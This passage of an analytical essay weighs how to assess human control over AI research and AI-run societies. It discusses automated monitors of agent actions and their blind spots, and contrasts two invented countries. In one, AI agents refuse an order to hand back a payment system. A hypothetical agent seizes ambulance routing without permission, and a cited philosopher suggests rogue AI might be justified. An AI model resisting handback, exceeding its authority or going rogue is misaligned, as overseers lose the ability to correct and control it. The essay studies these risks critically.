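The index counts work, but some work matters far more than the rest. People have kept nearly all the important decisions if the 26% consists of fixing bugs and running routine experiments, but not if it includes choosing which behaviours to reward in training. OpenAI provides more relevant evidence when it reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. But a small fraction of the text could still have a large influence, since an agent might write 50,000 words for a long program and only 50 to advise researchers to drop one research direction for another. An assessor would have to find out how often researchers follow such advice.

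Anthropic's account of human supervision leaves a similar gap. About 30,000 agents work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it is taken and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passes about 50 to people. If each took an hour to read, one full-time employee could almost read them all. The number of blocked actions also doesn't show how many dangerous ones got through. Planting errors and counting how many the monitor misses could help reveal that.

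Staff also supervise their own agents. Business Today reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so people are evidently still part of the process. That may change, because agents that never had to wait could do up to five times as much work.

Nearly all of this is self-reported, and self-reports on this subject have a poor record. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of Anthropic's staff and judged that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. By October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees were estimating in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster, which METR called very weak evidence. METR's own findings are the best available check, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most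 of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. He may be right, but without that evidence readers have to trust METR's judgement.

The verdict for late 2026 is that people at both companies controlled their AI research, since they set its aims and could stop it. But they were delegating more each month, and nobody had shown that they could work at close to the current pace without the agents. An assessor should have moderate confidence in this verdict and set a date to repeat the assessment, because a figure that rose from under 1% to 26% in six months can make any verdict out of date. The verdict is worse for the public, since most people never had any control over this research.

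### Two invented societies

Averland and Brackland are invented countries in which AI agents do most of the work. The figures below are for wealth, but computing hardware, energy and armed force follow the same pattern in both countries.

In Averland, AI agents run the ministries and most large firms. Each agent's appointment lasts two years and has a written scope, and an elected, all-human parliament can end any appointment. Parliament also debates the total delegated to AI agents every year and has set a limit on it. The law lets AI agents own property, and they own a tenth of the country's wealth. People sign only the largest decisions. Every year one ministry, chosen at short notice, has to work without its agents. The last ministry tested restored urgent services in ten days and everything else in 90.

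In Brackland, the law allows only humans to own anything, and a human official signs every decision. The AI agents arrived 15 years ago under permanent contracts. The ministers who signed those contracts had no advice except summaries the agents had written. The agents now choose which proposals officials see. When the finance ministry ordered them to hand back the payment system as a trial, they cited their contract and kept running it. No one on the staff could have run it anyway. Average income in Brackland is a quarter higher than in Averland.

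| Measure | Averland | Brackland |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth people hold by legal title | 90% | 100% |
| Income that reaches people | 88% | 100% |
| Decisions a person signs | 15% | 100% |
| Wealth people could take back in 90 days, ten years ago | 87% | 40% |
| The same, today | 87% | 0% |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch, out of 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Public goals within reach, out of 100 | 80 | 10 |
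| Feasible baseline | 80 to 88 | 75 to 85 |
| **Did people appoint the agents?** | Yes | No |
| **Shortfall against what was feasible** | 0 to 8 goals | 65 to 75 goals |
| **Is the human share stable?** | Yes | No |

People in Averland are in control, although they make few of the decisions. They chose their agents and choose again every two years. No arrangement open to them would let them reach more than eight additional goals, and what they can take back hasn't shrunk in ten years. Their reviewers catch 90% of planted errors (confidence interval 82% to 98%).

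The weak point is dependence on the agents. If they all failed or went rogue together, people, who now make only 15% of decisions themselves, would have to take over the rest. The yearly drill covers only one ministry at a time, so the assessor should recommend a drill that covers several ministries at once.

People in Brackland have lost control, although they own and sign everything. The ministers did not know enough to make a valid appointment. Averland's experience suggests that renewable appointments would have worked in Brackland too, so the loss was avoidable when the ministers signed. Officials approved all 50 planted errors, which is consistent with a true catch rate between zero and about 6%, so their signatures are a very weak check. The ten goals still within reach are ones where the agents happen to offer officials a real choice.

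The agents in Brackland do what their contracts specify, so none has gone rogue. The verdict therefore relies on the official definitions of loss of control rather than Carlsmith's.

### When the tests disagree

Most real cases will be mixed, unlike Averland, which passes every test, and Brackland, which fails them all. Suppose a port city freely leases its harbour to AI agents for 20 years, and the human share of its trade falls as a result. The city passes the appointment test but fails the share test. People chose this decline, so the assessor's main task is to check that the lease really ends and that people will be able to run the harbour when it does.

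Suppose an AI agent takes over ambulance routing during a power cut without anyone's permission, then hands it back the next morning when the dispatchers ask. The agent exceeded its authority, and the dispatchers should find out why. But after the handover, humans have the same share of control as before, so it would be wrong to report that the city had lost control of its ambulances.

If no treaty was possible between the two states with AI-run air defences, their people have very little control but no shortfall. The assessor should report both facts. Readers would think all was well if the report left out the low level of control, and they would blame the wrong people if it didn't say that no treaty was possible.

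An apparent disagreement may also be a measurement error, so the assessor should first repeat the measurement that stands out. If the results still conflict, the assessor should give the most weight to the finding on reversibility. As long as people can still take power back, they can replace a badly chosen agent or change the rules if their share is falling. If they can't, they will be unable to correct the situation when it changes, even if the results on the other tests are good now.

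When two findings conflict, the assessor should report both rather than choose a verdict halfway between them. A council can work out what to do next from "The city chose this and may be unable to undo it", but not from "moderate control".

### A single index or minimum thresholds

Governments and journalists would like one number. Suppose an index averages four of the measures from the table, with equal weights.

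| | Title | Income | Signed decisions | Can take back | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averland | 90 | 88 | 15 | 87 | 70 |
| Brackland | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 |

Brackland ranks above Averland because its perfect scores on paper outweigh its zero on the only measure of whether people could change anything. Raising that measure's weight from 25% to 30% would put Averland ahead, so the ranking depends on a choice of weights that few readers would look at.

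The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, is an improvement because a zero on any score makes the whole index zero. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010, partly so that a high score on one dimension could no longer fully offset a low one. By this method, Brackland scores 0 and Averland 57. But if Brackland's people could take back 11% of their wealth, Brackland would score 58 and lead again, even though the agents would still have irreversible control of nearly everything.

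With minimum thresholds, a country has to reach a set level on every measure, and nothing makes up for falling short on one. A parliament might require that people can take back at least 60% of wealth within 90 days, that reviewers catch at least 80% of planted errors, and that people can reach at least 80% of the goals in the feasible baseline. Averland meets all three requirements. Brackland fails all three, no matter how much its people own.

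Thresholds have faults too, because someone has to pick the numbers and a country at 59% hardly differs from one at 61%. Measurement error also adds up. If each of five measurements has an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing a failure, a country that deserves to pass will fail at least one of them about 23% of the time. The assessor should therefore repeat any failed measurement, and publish the figures behind each pass so readers can see how close it was.

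It also matters who decides that someone has crossed a threshold, because people with access to much of the same data can disagree for months about one that sounds precise. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026, the company said that its models had not reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

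A threshold is also of little use without a consequence. IFP, an American policy institute, proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and, once a threshold is passed, shifting resources from them to other work, such as new uses of existing AI. Thresholds for human control could work the same way. If a yearly drill showed that recovery would take longer than 90 days, the law could bar further handovers in that ministry until a later drill succeeded.

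A single index can help track one country over time if its parts are shown beside it. Thresholds are better for reaching a verdict, because losing control in one essential respect can be enough to lose it altogether.

### Whether human control is worth keeping

People in Brackland might read the assessor's report and be unconcerned. They are rich, the trains run, and they see no reason to want the payment system back. Several serious arguments support their view.

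In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he calls very rough, AI risk researcher Tom Davidson suggests that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could do better on every count. Letting it make decisions could even increase people's effective control, because more of what they want would happen. Refusing to let it decide might be a grave mistake, much like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions.

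Davidson's argument depends on strong evidence that AI is deeply aligned. Without it, he is much more sympathetic to the worry about gradual disempowerment. He also accepts that the economic changes tend to concentrate wealth. He thinks that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. An assessor in Brackland would therefore look into how anyone knows that the agents are aligned, and which people would notice if they were not.

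The same question caused a public quarrel in November 2026, which Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Axios' sources said that many people at Anthropic want superintelligent systems to make some of humanity's decisions. Amodei denied holding this view. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for them. He thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

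Davidson judges decisions by whether they are good for people or what people would have wanted, but Amodei thinks it also matters that people made them. A parliament that appoints AI agents by a free vote, as Averland's does, arguably satisfies both views, as long as it can vote again on the appointments.

Amodei also distinguishes governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he is happy for AI to do. The distinction is sound for any single task but gets weaker as AI takes on more of them. Nobody in Brackland voted to be governed by AI, but the agents drafted the proposals, sorted them and ran the payment system, which left little governing for people to do.

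In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies know people don't want a handover, but he doubts the companies have an alternative. The only less harmful plan he can find is not to build superintelligent AI at all. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who did not want a benevolent AI to rule people but saw no other option once superintelligence arrives. If people really had no other option, that future would count under the feasibility test as something that happened to them rather than something they chose.

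A peaceful loss of relative power may be acceptable even if AI judgement isn't superior. Before 1918, men held all the votes in British parliamentary elections, and from 1928 they held slightly under half. Justice required that loss. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems may well be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and that people might then owe them protections, resources or a part in politics. In that case, a falling human share of power could be a sign of fairness. The comparison is limited, though, because a company can copy an AI system a million times overnight, and if every copy had a vote, whoever made the copies could win every election.

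Control itself may also be wrong. Carlsmith discusses this possibility in an appendix and admits that it troubles him about his own work. If AI systems are moral patients, he writes, then methods for keeping them safe amount to confining, watching, altering and deleting workers who have no pay and no rights. Some of them might be justified in going rogue, even by human moral standards, and if the alternative were a human dictator, the future might be better for it. He still thinks people should learn how to prevent rogue behaviour, but treats the question of when they may use that ability as separate and much harder.

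The philosopher Sven Nyholm reaches a related conclusion in *A New Control Problem?* (2022) without claiming that present machines have feelings. He argues that self-control is a virtue but that wanting complete control over another person is wrong. The more a robot resembles a person, he argues, the more troubling it becomes, at least symbolically, to want complete control over it. On his view, more control isn't always better, so an assessor shouldn't treat a high score as good in itself.

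But people can be wrong about any of these. They may misjudge whether AI systems are aligned, whether those systems have moral status, or what they themselves will want in 50 years. If they can reverse a handover, they can correct the mistake. A simple calculation shows how much reversibility is worth and when it isn't worth having.

Suppose a permanent handover is worth 100 if the AI systems are aligned and 0 if they are not. A revocable handover is worth 95 with aligned systems, because keeping up drills and human experts reduces the value by 5. With misaligned systems, it is worth 42 on average, because people have a 60% chance of noticing in time to save 70. If people are 80% sure the systems are aligned, the permanent handover is worth 80 and the revocable one is worth 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 42 = 84.4. The permanent handover is better only if they are more than about 89% sure. If staying able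 to reverse the handover reduces the value by 20 instead of 5, that threshold falls to about 68%.

These numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides would need to settle. Someone has less reason to preserve reversibility if they think that human checks will soon be very burdensome, or that people would never notice misalignment in time, but strong reason to preserve it if they doubt that anyone can be 89% sure about a superintelligent system. Carlsmith leans towards caution. He accepts that people might one day be right to hand over their role entirely, but wants them first to use safe AI systems as honest and capable assistants, so that they understand as much as possible before they decide.

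Keeping decisions reversible can conflict with the claims of AI systems, but less than it first appears. Voters can dismiss a minister without owning or altering the minister. People could likewise keep the right to remove an AI agent from a ministry or an army while giving up much of their power to own, alter or delete it. Averland needs the power to dismiss its agents, but it isn't clear that it needs the power to delete them. An assessor should therefore record separately whether people can take back an office and what they can do to the agent that holds it.
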